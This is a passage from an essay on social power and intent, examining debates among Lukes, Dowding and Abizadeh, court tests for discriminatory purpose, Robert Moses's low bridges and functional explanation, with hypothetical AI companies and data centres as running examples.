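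They are most interested in the possibility that the effort was made long ago. They cite John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian mining area as an example of how open conflict can give way to control over which issues arise, and finally to acquiescence. An observer who came only at the end would see mine owners getting what they wanted without acting, which is a serious problem for any account that looks at a single moment. But the owners at the end may not be the ones who won the original fight, so the history could show that somebody built the advantage deliberately without showing that its present beneficiaries did.

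Lukes and Haglund also do not accept that collective action problems are an alternative to power, because powerful people can create those problems or make them worse. They point out that weak legal protection in the United States leaves companies free to punish workers who try to form a union. When President Reagan broke the air traffic controllers' strike in the early 1980s, he showed how much workers could lose by striking. In the American South, racism kept white strikers from joining Black workers against the mining companies. The companies gained from that division whether or not they had encouraged it.

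Their most far-reaching objection is to the assumption that power must be deliberate and active. Officials who follow routine procedures can change people's lives in ways they never foresaw, and investors can put strangers out of work without knowing they exist. A country can also show its power by not acting, as they say the United States did under George W. Bush by not ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Some actions are signs of weakness, as when a greengrocer in an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel puts up a sign reading "Workers of the World, Unite!" because he wants the regime to leave him in peace.

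If inaction can count as power, we have to decide which inaction counts, since everyone fails to do countless things every day. Lukes and Haglund count a failure to act only if the action was feasible and we could hold the person responsible for not taking it. Judging who has power then depends partly on judging who should have acted, so two researchers who agree on all the facts may still disagree about who has power. Lukes and Haglund accept this and think it is true of every definition of power, including Dowding's.

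The wider definition doesn't help the benefit inference. If people can have and use power without intending its effects, showing that a group used power doesn't show that it intended anything. Lukes and Haglund also grant that an investigator must always show that power was present rather than assume it. On the narrower definition, a finding of social power would at least show that the group could deliberately change other people's incentives.

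The argument was still going in 2021, after a new edition of Dowding's book. Lukes described it as a disagreement about why dominated people seem to acquiesce willingly. By his account, Dowding attributes this to luck, while Lukes thinks the explanation is more likely to be power, which may be most effective when it is hardest to observe.

In *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, Dowding (2021) continued to trace powerlessness to collective action problems and discussed how systematic luck bears on individual responsibility. The title suggests a partial resolution in which each member of an advantaged group is lucky to belong to it, while the group as a whole has power. For example, a white man may do nothing to earn the deference he receives, even if white men collectively could defend the arrangements that produce it.

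In his notes, Dowding separates power in use, which we identify by the change it makes, from the power people hold, which we identify by their resources. This distinction lets a researcher estimate a company's power before anyone knows who gained from a trend. It also invites the charge that Dowding has confused power with its instruments, which Lukes calls the vehicle fallacy. Dowding answers those who say power is too vague to measure by pointing out that engineers design devices around convective heat transfer, even though it is hard to measure precisely. He also applies his earlier test to a case of actual resistance, arguing that when oppressed people fight back, as in the Black Lives Matter movement, their oppressors' reactions show the power those oppressors hold.

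### Getting your way without lifting a finger

Abizadeh rejects the choice between acting and being lucky, arguing that some people are so powerful that they don't need to act. His example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen know his aims so well that they carry out his wishes before he speaks. When they learn that a police officer is building a case against him, they kill the officer without telling him. By Barry's definition, the godfather was lucky because he got what he wanted without trying. Abizadeh thinks that not having to try is a sign of the godfather's power, and that lesser gangsters, who have to plead, bribe and check every detail themselves, would envy him for it.

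He takes power to be the capacity to obtain what one might want, and he tests for it in three ways. One of these, the *welcome test*, applies to every kind of power. Looking back, we ask whether the person favoured the outcome. A man who takes out his wallet to give to a beggar and is then mugged helped to cause the mugging, but he exercised no power, because he didn't want to be mugged. An undercover police officer who did the same to catch the mugger would have exercised power. Looking forward, we ask whether the outcome would occur if the person favoured it. John Stuart Mill had power over his wife in this sense under Victorian law, although he deplored it and may never have used it.

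The other two tests apply only to what Abizadeh calls *agential power*, the kind that people exercise by acting. The *intentional action test* requires that the outcome result from something the person did intentionally. The *linkage test* requires that the person's favourable attitude to the outcome help explain why they acted. Without the linkage test, anyone whose actions had a side effect they liked would count as having exercised power to produce it.

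Even agential power, the most active kind, doesn't require that a person intended the particular outcome. Abizadeh imagines a film mogul who uses his hold over women's careers to coerce them into sex. Fear of him makes women on set defer to his artistic judgement, and eventually a court sends him to prison. He planned neither result. Abizadeh says the mogul exercised power in producing the deference, because he liked it out of the same wish to subordinate women that drove his crimes. He also caused his imprisonment, but that wasn't an exercise of his power because he didn't want it.

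A person can drive an outcome without being indispensable to it. Suppose three assassins push a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot, and any two of them would have been strong enough. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died without his help. If a driver had to be indispensable, none of them would count as one, yet each plainly helped to kill. Abizadeh treats each man as a partial cause because he belongs to a pair that could have pushed the car over together, though neither member could have done it alone. Similarly, an accuser can say that several firms together drove a trend in their industry, even if any one of them could have stayed out without changing it, but must then show that they all pushed for it.

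Abizadeh calls power that works without intentional action *elicitory power*. It has to pass only the welcome test, which requires both that the person welcomes the outcome and that outcomes in general would change if the person's preferences did. The godfather passes this test. If he came to want the officer alive, his henchmen would leave the officer alone. Abizadeh calls elicitory power *structural power* when people have it because of their position in a social structure.

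Abizadeh uses variations on the case to answer the objection that the godfather's power rests on action because his henchmen fear what he would do if they failed him. One godfather is a figurehead who can't punish anyone, and his men serve him because rival gangs would destroy them all if he fell. Another is old and bedridden, with no rivals left, and his men serve him out of habit. Neither could take revenge, but each still gets what he wants, and what he gets depends on what he wants. The figurehead case also shows that this kind of power can be far from control, since his depends on the gang wars continuing.

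Abizadeh doesn't treat power as bad in itself. In a society where people reliably give up their seats to anyone in physical difficulty, everyone has the structural power to get a seat when they need one. Calling a group structurally powerful is therefore not, by itself, a criticism of the group.

### How investment constrains governments

Business offers the most important real case of power without action. Governments want to win elections, and voters punish them for unemployment. Many jobs depend on private investment, and investors put their money where they expect the best return after tax. If a government raises its corporate tax, some investors will go elsewhere and jobs will disappear. Ministers can foresee this, so they keep the tax low without any investor having to ask.

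Abizadeh calls his version the Capitalist Giant. The owner of an enormous corporation invests wherever taxes are lowest, and the government knows he would leave if it raised them. He aims to maximise profit and has no wish to harm anyone. He doesn't need to have threatened or punished a government before, because ministers can predict his response from his position in the economy.

Dowding argues that capitalists are lucky partly because political parties compete with each other. Lukes and Haglund reply that this competition makes politicians rely on capitalists, because the chances of re-election depend on how investors behave. The two sides largely agree about what happens but disagree about what to call it. Lukes and Haglund add that political choices make this pressure stronger in some countries than in others. The pressure also depends on whether a company can leave, which is easier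 for a software firm than for a mining company tied to its ore deposits.

Barry himself did not put capitalists' good fortune down to luck. In *Capitalists rule ok?*, Barry (2002) argued that any reason for denying that owners of capital have power over governments would be an equally good reason for denying that voters do. Pensioners rarely have to march on parliament, because politicians expect them to vote against anyone who cuts pensions. If we call that power, we can't deny that investors have power merely because they too get results by being predictable. The same goes for consumers, whose expected purchases determine what companies make.

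That argument is persuasive, and Dowding's own test seems to support it. A corporation that can leave has an obvious way to respond when a government challenges its interests, so by that test it is powerful even if it has never used its power.

The harder case is Abizadeh's "Immobile Little Capitalist", who owns a small business and can't move because of her family. Hundreds of other small owners in the area can move, so the government keeps taxes low to retain them. She gets the tax rate she wants, but her own preferences have no effect on it, and she could do nothing if the government raised it. By Dowding's test, she is merely lucky, but Abizadeh says that she has structural power.

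His reason is that the policy would still follow her preferences if circumstances changed. If small firms came to depend on highly skilled workers and only a well-funded school system could supply them, small owners would want better schools and the taxes to pay for them. The government would then raise taxes to keep the owners who could move away, and she would again get what she wanted. He contrasts her with someone who benefits from a reliable supply of clean water, but who would still get water from the tap if they came to want kombucha instead.

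A critic could object that Abizadeh changes everyone's preferences in one example and a single person's in the other. If the immobile owner alone came to want higher taxes, perhaps because her children were at the local school, the tax rate would stay the same, and she would be like the lone kombucha drinker. Abizadeh can answer that the owner's preferences usually move with those of other owners because they share a position in the economy. That is true, but it suggests that the power belongs to the whole group of owners and that she is a lucky member. He comes close to accepting this when he discusses blame. He suspects that it is inappropriate to resent people whose power comes only from sharing preferences with others, although we might still demand that they help prevent the result.

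A company's warning to ministers can be a forecast or a threat. If the company says that a tax would make its factory unprofitable and that it would have to close, it may only be giving a forecast. If the factory would remain profitable and the company says it will close it to punish ministers, it is making a threat. Both might persuade ministers to drop the tax, but only the threat is a deliberate attempt to make the tax more harmful to ministers, because it commits the company to something it would not otherwise do. If ministers guess the company's response without being told, an outsider has no warning to examine.

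### An AI firm that never lobbied

Suppose a government gives tax relief to new data centres because ministers want the country to keep up in AI. A firm that was already building several saves a lot of money. Nobody at the firm lobbied for the relief or knew it was coming.

By Barry's definitions, the entire gain is luck. The firm may also have power, but that depends on how much opposition it could have overcome, which can't be inferred from a measure that passed unopposed. Dowding would call the luck systematic if governments regularly favour firms in this position. To find out whether the firm is also powerful, he would wait to see whether it could resist a later government's attempt to withdraw the relief.

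Lukes and Haglund would ask why ministers acted. If ministers feared that AI firms would build abroad, the firms' power helped produce the relief, even though nobody at the firms intended it. The same would be true if ministers had absorbed the industry's view of what keeping up in AI requires.

For Abizadeh, the answer depends on what ministers would have done if firms of this kind had wanted something else. The firm has structural power if ministers would have offered quick connections to the electricity grid had such firms cared more about those and less about tax. It merely benefited if ministers designed the relief for hospital computer systems and would have kept it whatever AI firms wanted.

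In a variant of this case, the firm knew about the bill, and its staff followed every stage with instructions to step in if it ran into trouble. The bill never did, so they stayed silent. Abizadeh calls this *invigilating*. His example is a farmer who needs rain today and has a rainmaking machine, but leaves it off because it is already raining. He holds that she exercised power to ensure rain, although she didn't cause it. Likewise, the firm wanted the relief and was ready to fight for it, but the relief would have passed even if the firm had never existed.

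A second firm ignored the bill, but its habit of building wherever taxes were lowest had frightened ministers into proposing it. This firm helped cause the relief without aiming at it. Abizadeh would call both firms powerful. But under the benefit inference, a beneficiary both caused the result and intended it, which is true of neither firm.

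## Intended, foreseen and merely welcome outcomes

An accuser who has shown that a company drove a trend must still show what the company intended. Suppose an AI company builds a data centre so large that it takes most of the spare electricity in its region and much of the year's supply of advanced chips. The prices of both rise, and two smaller rivals stop training their own models. They would have continued if the company hadn't built the data centre, so the company caused them to stop, but it may not have intended to.

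### Five relations to one outcome

The company's managers may have *aimed* at the rivals' departure even if they didn't want it for its own sake. If they planned to win the rivals' customers by making chips too expensive for the rivals to buy, the departure was a means to higher sales, and people intend the means they choose as well as the ends.

Or the managers may have accepted the departure as a *known side effect*. They wanted the capacity to train a better model, and they went ahead after their analysts told them the two rivals would not survive. If the analysts had put the chance of the rivals failing at one in five, the managers would only have *run a risk* of driving them out.

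Managers who never thought about the rivals could still have *welcomed* their disappearance. They could also have *exploited* it by raising prices or hiring the engineers who had lost their jobs. People sometimes exploit an outcome they regret, as when a company hires staff from a bankrupt supplier it had tried to save.

The company could make the same money in all five cases, so we can't tell from its gain which one is true, but we might be able to tell from its later behaviour. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people who intend something keep track of whether it is happening and adjust what they do if it isn't. If one rival finds a cheap source of chips and survives, managers who aimed to drive it out have a reason to buy up that source too. Managers who merely foresaw its departure have no such reason and may not notice that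 the rival survived.

Ethicists have long distinguished intended harm from foreseen harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the view that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Someone who rejects that moral claim may still need the distinction to describe what the managers did. Someone who finds no aim may still conclude that power was involved, because Abizadeh's linkage test requires only that a favourable attitude help explain the action.

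A person's relation to an outcome can also change over time. If the managers were surprised when their rivals left, but then built a second data centre to drive out the remaining competitors, they aimed at that result only the second time.

### Would the company have built it anyway?

One way to test whether somebody aimed at an effect is to ask whether they would have acted differently if they had expected it not to happen. If the managers would not have built the same data centre had they been sure that the rivals would survive, the rivals' departure was probably part of their reason for building.

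The test works better on particular choices than on whole projects. Suppose the company needs 600 megawatts for its own models but builds 1,000. The extra 400 cost $4 billion, and will earn $3 billion if the rivals stay and $6 billion if they leave. We can't infer the managers' attitude to the rivals from the first 600 megawatts, because the company needed them anyway. But if *p* is the chance that the rivals leave, the extra 400 have expected earnings in billions of 3 + 3*p*, which exceeds their cost only when *p* is greater than one third. Managers who cared about profit must therefore have thought the rivals had more than a one in three chance of leaving. We still wouldn't know whether they built the extra capacity to push the rivals out or to serve the customers of rivals who were leaving anyway.

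Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* describes a purchase that is hard to explain unless the buyer wanted its side effect. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his Chicago reaper factory while he was fighting the union of skilled iron moulders. Unskilled workers could operate the machines, which made worse castings than the old process and cost more to run. The company abandoned them after three years, by which time it had broken the union. McCormick had spoken of a chance to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the union's organisers. This remark is stronger evidence of his purpose than the poor castings, since the machines were largely untested and he might have expected them to work.

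The counterfactual test fails when someone has two reasons, each sufficient on its own. The managers might want both a better model and the ruin of their rivals, and want each enough to build the data centre for that reason alone. They would then have built it even if their rivals had been certain to survive, but they still aimed to ruin them. So proof that a company would have gone ahead anyway does not show that it wasn't trying to ruin its rivals.

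Sometimes it is also impossible to imagine the effect away. Suppose the company buys every advanced chip on the market, and its managers say they intended only to own the chips and merely foresaw that nobody else would have any. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the worry that what looks like an intended harm may turn out to be an intended neutral effect closely tied to a foreseen bad one. Warren Quinn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepted that some harms the doctrine of double effect seems to condemn are arguably not intentional, and looked for the moral difference elsewhere. An accuser can avoid the problem by saying that the managers set out to buy every chip and knew this would leave everyone else without any. That charge is still serious, and it doesn't depend on whether the managers intended to leave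 others without chips.

### "Because of" and "in spite of"

American courts have had to infer a public body's intent from the effects of its decisions. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts placed every veteran who passed a civil service examination ahead of every non-veteran, whatever their scores, and the preference lasted for life. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men. On each of 50 sample lists of candidates, at least one woman had lost her place to a veteran with a lower score. Helen Feeney, who had competed for state jobs, argued that the law discriminated against women.

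Feeney relied on the legal presumption that people intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of their actions. A lower court judge had said that the harm to women followed from the law as surely as heads must be down if tails is up. The Supreme Court agreed that the legislators must have known that most veterans were men. But it held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than knowledge. Feeney had to show that the legislature chose or reaffirmed the policy at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its effect on women. The Court found no evidence of this and ruled against her.

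Feeney had conceded that the law was not a pretext for discrimination, which made her case much harder. In a concurring opinion, Justice Stevens noted that the veterans' preference disadvantaged 1,867,000 men as well as 2,954,000 women, and he took this as evidence that it was not intended to benefit men as a class.

The law's history approximates the counterfactual test. The absolute preference that Massachusetts enacted in 1896 covered only Civil War veterans, most of whom were past middle age. Only 32 of the 2,031 men who applied for civil service jobs that year were veterans. The legislature therefore chose the policy when it did women very little harm, which suggests that it wanted to help veterans. This is weaker evidence about the legislators who renewed the preference after two world wars, when the harm to women was severe.

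Justice Marshall, dissenting, observed that a legislature can intend both to help one group and to hurt another. Most other states gave veterans extra points or used their status to break ties, and only four had a preference as broad as Massachusetts's. Until 1971, the state had also exempted jobs "especially calling for women", which in practice were mostly low-grade clerical and secretarial posts. He inferred that legislators knew what the preference did to women and softened it only where they thought women belonged. The majority answered that the exemption dated from 1896 and was meant to preserve an existing practice of hiring one sex for some jobs.

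Marshall was right to ask about the alternatives, because the choice of a harsher policy needs explaining if a milder one would achieve the stated aim equally well. But the absolute preference gave veterans more than extra points would have, so legislators who cared only about veterans could also have chosen it.

The justices disagreed more about who has to prove intent than about what it is. Marshall wanted the state to show that sex had played no part, because the harm was so foreseeable and disproportionate. The majority accepted that an inevitable harm can support a strong inference that somebody wanted it, but added that "an inference is a working tool, not a synonym for proof."

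Two years earlier, in *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court had listed the kinds of evidence that can prove such an inference. A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land where a non-profit developer wanted to build racially integrated, low-cost housing, and the Court looked for signs that race had been a motive.

| Kind of evidence | What would raise suspicion | What the Court found |
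|---|---|---|
| Effect | The decision weighs more heavily on one group | Minorities made up 18% of the area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for the housing |
| History | Officials have acted from the same motive before | The village had adopted its policy on where to allow flats long before the proposal |
| Sequence of events | Officials change the rules when they learn of the plan | The village had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959 |
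| Procedure | Officials skip their usual steps | The village followed its usual procedure and added two hearings, though nobody asked the village planner for his opinion |
| Substance | The decision goes against factors that officials usually consider important | The board relied on familiar zoning criteria |
| Records | Minutes, reports or statements reveal the motive | The minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning |
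| Testimony | A decision-maker reveals the motive under questioning | One board member testified, and nothing she said suggested a racial motive |

The effect on minorities was the only factor that clearly favoured the developer, and the Court called such an effect a starting point. It said that an effect can show intent by itself when nothing but race could explain it, but that such cases are rare.

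The Court also dealt with the problem of two sufficient reasons. If the developer had shown that race was one of the village's motives, the village would then have had to prove that it would have refused anyway. Proving this would have won the village the case, but it would not have shown that race played no part.

These rules apply to public bodies accused of discrimination, not to private companies accused of seeking market power. A court that finds intent unproven also hasn't found that it was absent. A historian can still use the same list and conclude that intent was probably present where a judge would have to dismiss the claim.

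### When a group intends something

Some of the people who opposed the Arlington Heights housing at public hearings may well have been hostile to minorities. The trial judge acknowledged this but held that it did not show what had motivated the village. He had to look for the motive among the people who made the decision, which is harder when they have different reasons for making it.

Suppose three directors approve the data centre. One wants a better model, another fears a shortage of chips, and the third wants to ruin the two rivals. The vote is unanimous, but no reason has a majority. The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a corporation has its own intentions because it has rules about who decides, and policies that turn individual votes into corporate acts. On that view, the third director's wish becomes the company's aim only if the board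 adopts it as a reason for building. But a board can easily avoid adopting an ugly reason in writing. If the project needed all three votes, and the third director would have voted no if the project had posed no threat to the rivals, his wish helped decide the outcome, whatever the minutes record.

An industry or a class usually has no board to decide for it. Bratman argued that its members can still intend something together if each intends that they do it jointly, their plans fit together, and they all know this about one another. A cartel that agrees to buy up chips meets these conditions, but five companies that each build an enormous data centre for fear of the other four do not, even if together they price out everyone else.

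The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault thought that power could have aims that no one had chosen. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), he described relations of power as "intentional and nonsubjective". In his account, officials, doctors and employers each pursue limited aims, and their tactics come to support one another. Together these tactics form a strategy whose logic an observer can follow, although no person or committee devised it. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he noted that critics had complained for 150 years that prisons produce criminals. He suggested that this failure was useful, since a known population of offenders is easier to watch and can supply informers.

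Jon Elster, a philosopher of social science, objected in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that Foucault wrote as if a useful effect explained a practice, without identifying anyone who maintained the practice for that effect. The objection seems right, because an aim that nobody holds is hard to distinguish from an effect that suits somebody. A defender could reply that the local aims are real and that someone with the authority to reform the prisons left them alone because informers were useful. That may be true, but it is a claim about what particular people wanted, which evidence could disprove.

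Winner makes a related claim about the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers began developing in the late 1940s. It cut harvesting costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose substantially. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the machine's developers had no wish to concentrate the industry.

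Winner concludes that such cases go beyond the categories of "intended" and "unintended", because decades of agricultural research had stacked the deck in favour of large farms. The metaphor is unfortunate because it implies that someone did this deliberately. The categories also work better than he allows if we apply them to particular people at particular times. The engineers of the 1950s may have run a risk they hadn't thought about. But by the time lawyers for farm workers sued the university over its research, its officials knew what the complaint was, and anyone who approved a similar project afterwards at least accepted a known side effect.

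### Robert Moses's low bridges

People can easily read intentions into the shape of what others build. Robert Moses directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s onwards, and some 200 overpasses on Long Island, many of them above his parkways, are unusually low. Some leave only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974), argued that Moses had made them low on purpose. Winner made the story famous as an example of prejudice built into physical structures. In Winner's account, the bridges kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, away from the park at Jones Beach. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

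*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traced the evidence about the bridges to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, noticed a low bridge decades after Moses built it, measured the next one, and felt sure that Moses had made them low on purpose. Koppelman was inferring that purpose from the design, so his account adds little evidence beyond the measurements, and only Shapiro claimed to know about the order.

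Joerges also offered innocent explanations. American parkways generally excluded buses and other commercial vehicles, no matter who built the roads, and higher bridges would have cost considerably more. He still thought Moses a "structural racist" whose policies left racial inequality untouched, but he did not think the bridges proved much about him. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), a reply to critics, Joerges denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account.

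The ban on buses is an important objection to Caro's story, because Moses didn't need low bridges to keep out vehicles that couldn't use the road anyway. A defender can answer that a later official could easily lift the ban, but would have to rebuild the bridges to let buses through. This motive is plausible, but its plausibility isn't evidence that Moses had it.

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell who had long doubted the story, tested it in 2017. The Washington Post reports that he compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. All the early parkways banned buses, so if the ban explained the low bridges, the two groups should have been about the same height. Those on the Southern State were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives their average clearance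 on the eastbound side as 107.6 inches (just under nine feet), with four below eight feet. Campanella concluded that Shapiro appeared to be right.

This comparison is much better evidence than the height of the bridges alone, because it shows what other designers built under the same rules. But it is not enough without Shapiro's testimony. Joerges mentions that Moses took great care to fit each bridge to its surroundings, so a taste for low bridges in a landscaped park could have produced the same measurements. Together, the testimony and the comparison make it more likely than not that Moses wanted to keep buses out, but they are weaker evidence that race was the reason.

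Even if Moses did intend to exclude Black New Yorkers, the bridges may not have kept them away. Joerges notes that they could reach Long Island's beaches by other roads and by rail, and that few poor Black families seem to visit Jones Beach even now, when many more own cars. Brey (2005), in *Artifacts as Social Agents*, adds that a nine-foot bridge excludes poor people only where they depend on taller buses and have no easy alternative. He also remarks that the bridges now keep out camper vans, an effect nobody claims Moses intended.

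### Why observers see intent

In a 2003 study of how readily people describe an effect as intentional, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. Of the people who read this version, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. The rest read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and 77% of them said that he did not help the environment intentionally.

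The chairman has the same attitude in both stories, since he foresees a side effect and ignores it. People's answers changed because the side effect was bad in one and good in the other. The finding has held up very well. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 people in *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large replication project. Participants rated how intentionally the chairman had acted on a seven-point scale, averaging about 5.3 for the harm and 2.2 for the help.

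Knobe didn't think his subjects had made a mistake. He came to believe that moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. If so, two people could agree on everything the data centre's managers thought and wanted, and still disagree about whether the managers drove out their rivals "intentionally", because only one of them thinks the rivals' departure was bad. They would do better to ask whether the managers aimed to drive their rivals out. Even so, it may be hard to pin down how people ordinarily distinguish what someone aims at from what they only foresee. Fitzpatrick, in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, complains that psychologists who believe people unconsciously apply double effect have said surprisingly little about how people tell intended consequences from foreseen ones.

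The psychologist Evelyn Rosset proposed a more general bias in *It's No Accident* (2008). She gave people sentences describing actions, such as popping a balloon, and asked whether each action was done on purpose or by accident. Most of the sentences described things that people usually do by accident. Participants who had about two and a half seconds to answer judged more of the actions to be deliberate than those who had five. Rosset concluded that people assume intention automatically and need time and effort to override the assumption.

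The evidence for this bias is weaker than the evidence for Knobe's effect. In 2012, Jamie Hughes and colleagues published results that they interpreted as evidence against it, but Robert Brotherton and Christopher French reported in *Intention Seekers* (2015) that people who saw more intention in ambiguous events were also more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. We can't infer much from either result about an analyst who spends a year studying an industry, since Rosset's effect is supposed to weaken when people have time to think.

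Even if the bias is real and strong, it does not show that any particular accusation is false. Suppose somebody planned 20 out of 100 trends, and suspicious observers allege a plan behind 18 of the planned trends and 48 of the unplanned ones. They are wrong in 48 of their 66 accusations, but 27% of the trends they complain about were planned, compared with 20% of all the trends. Their accusation is poor evidence, but it makes a plan slightly more likely. If they alleged a plan behind all 100 trends, we would learn nothing from them, and the chance would stay at 20%. It would fall below 20% only if they alleged a plan behind a larger share of the unplanned trends than of the planned ones.

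Evidence that an accuser is biased gives us a reason to ignore the accuser's confidence and look at the evidence directly. The same applies to executives who describe every harm they cause as an unfortunate side effect, since they have their own reasons to see it that way. McCormick's remark about the bad element among his men would be just as good evidence even if the person who found it saw plots everywhere.

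## How power can concentrate without anyone planning it

An executive who calls her company's dominance a side effect should explain what else produced it. The benefits of a trend may have helped cause it even though nobody aimed at them. A *functional explanation* explains why something exists or persists by its effects. In an essay in Roemer's collection *Analytical Marxism* (1986), the philosopher G. A. Cohen gives two examples. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, and shoe factories are large because large factories make shoes more cheaply. Only the second example could involve intent, since factory owners may have been aiming for the savings.

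An effect can't cause something that came before it, so Cohen bases the explanation on earlier circumstances. Before birds had hollow bones, it was already true that such bones would help them fly, and that fact explains the bones. If this kind of explanation also works for societies, a critic of the AI industry could drop the claim that anyone intended to concentrate power and still say that power became concentrated because this benefits the companies.

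### Benefits that feed back

Jon Elster accepts explaining something by its benefits only if somebody can show how those benefits feed back to whatever produced them. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, he gives the example of a child who first cries because something hurts. The crying brings the parents, and their attention leads the child to cry more than it otherwise would. Elster rejects the idea that blood feuds exist because they keep populations at a sustainable size. Feuds may have that effect, but we would also need to know how a smaller population leads families to go on killing each other. He advises us to treat the explanation as invalid until somebody finds such a mechanism.

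Without feedback, the benefit may be an accident, or it may share a cause with the thing it is supposed to explain. In Roemer's collection, Elster discusses an example of a shared cause from the historian Paul Veyne. The subjects of ancient rulers often accepted their lot. On Veyne's account, the rulers benefited from this acceptance but didn't produce it, and they could have kept power by force without it. Severe inequality made people resign themselves, because resignation was less painful than constant resentment, and the same inequality made their resignation useful to the rulers. An observer who asked only who benefited would have suspected the rulers of manipulation.

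Cohen replied that we can know that one thing explains another without knowing how. A child can know that a match lit because somebody struck it, even if she has never heard of friction or oxygen. He thought we could support a functional explanation in the same way with a *consequence law*, a law that a practice occurs whenever it would have a certain effect. Elster's example is that people rise from one class to another whenever this would make their society more prosperous. If researchers checked many societies and found that people moved up wherever it would help and nowhere else, they would have some reason to think that the benefit helped explain the movement.

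Elster came to think this reply was hard to fault in principle, but he doubts that it helps in practice. The rise of capitalism, for example, seems to be the only instance of the law that would explain it. There has also been only one AI industry. And Veyne's case fits a consequence law, since resignation occurred whenever it would be useful to rulers, even though its usefulness doesn't explain why it occurred.

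A broader law, that an industry concentrates whenever concentration would benefit its leading firms, would have more instances, but it is false. Almost any restaurant owner would gain if the competitors closed, and large towns still have dozens of restaurants. Anyone who explains concentration in AI by its benefits therefore has to say how AI differs from restaurants. The answer will probably be something like the cost of training a model, which is the kind of mechanism Elster wanted.

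Cohen complains that many Marxists show that a policy is useful to capitalism and then treat its usefulness as the explanation for the policy, without noticing that this is a further step.

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe was more optimistic about functional explanation than Elster. *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (Williams 2004), a set of seminar notes with replies by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, quotes Stinchcombe's view that many ordinary processes can supply a "reverse causal link" from an effect back to the practice that produces it. His example came from the Trobriand Islands, where people used magic most in the activities they had the least control over. Fishing on the open sea is dangerous and makes people anxious. Rituals calm them, so they keep performing them. In a safe lagoon, people have little anxiety to relieve and so little reason to use magic.

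Stinchcombe's account suggests a test. A practice that persists because of its effect should respond when something disturbs that effect, as a thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold. If the leading firms' profits keep an industry concentrated, then a threat to those profits should set off something that restores the concentration, and an investigator should be able to identify it.

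Wright adds a distinction that Stinchcombe blurred. Stinchcombe counted people's anticipation of an effect as one of the possible links. Elster calls that an intentional explanation and reserves "functional" for effects that feed back without anyone aiming at them. A leading firm that sees a threat and buys the rival is carrying out a plan, but the industry may become just as concentrated without anyone planning it if investors who have never thought about market structure move their money to whichever firm earns most.

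Competition between firms can provide this second kind of feedback, and Wright says Elster accepts this. Suppose twenty laboratories choose their research directions according to their founders' scientific tastes, and six happen to favour very large models. If large models work best, investors fund those six and the other fourteen close. Every surviving laboratory then favours an approach that benefits it, although none chose the approach for that reason. The AI Now Institute's remark that the field's preference for scale is "no coincidence" would be defensible if it meant this. But Elster warns that social conditions usually change faster than institutions can adapt to them, so we shouldn't assume that every feature of a surviving company helped it survive.

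*Ulysses and the Sirens* (Elster 1979) uses the need for feedback to challenge a common defence of a theory. When a government acts against business, some Marxists answer that the policy serves business in the long run. Elster objects that if a policy survives only through its benefits to business, the early losses should end it before the later gains arrive. Only someone who plans ahead can accept a loss now for the sake of a larger gain later. So a critic who says that a costly safety law exists because it will protect the largest AI companies in ten years is alleging a plan, and needs evidence of planning. Elster's argument may be slightly too strong, since a law can survive its bad years through inertia, but the distant benefit still wouldn't explain why it survived.

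### Reading aims back from effects

Political scientists often explain a law or an agency by the purpose it now serves. Pierson (2000), in *The Limits of Design*, argues that such an explanation is plausible only if the designers were well placed to get the effects they wanted, or if learning and competition later weeded out arrangements that worked badly.

Suppose a legislature requires independent safety tests for every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Ten years later, only three companies can afford the tests. This outcome alone doesn't show that the legislature, or companies influencing it, wanted to protect those three.

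The sociologist Bob Jessop's introduction to *Ograniczenia planowania*, the Polish translation of Pierson, lists four limits on design, all of which could apply here. The legislators may have required tests because testing seemed the proper thing to do, without asking what it would achieve. With an election two years away, they may not have cared what the market would look like in ten years. They may have had no idea how much the tests would cost. And if they made a mistake, they had no equivalent of a company's losses from which to learn of it.

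To infer that the legislators intended to protect the three companies because the law had that effect, we would therefore need reason to think that they wanted results, cared about distant ones and could predict them fairly well. If learning or competition made the law fit the companies' interests, its effects might explain why it survived, but we still couldn't infer from them what the legislators wanted.

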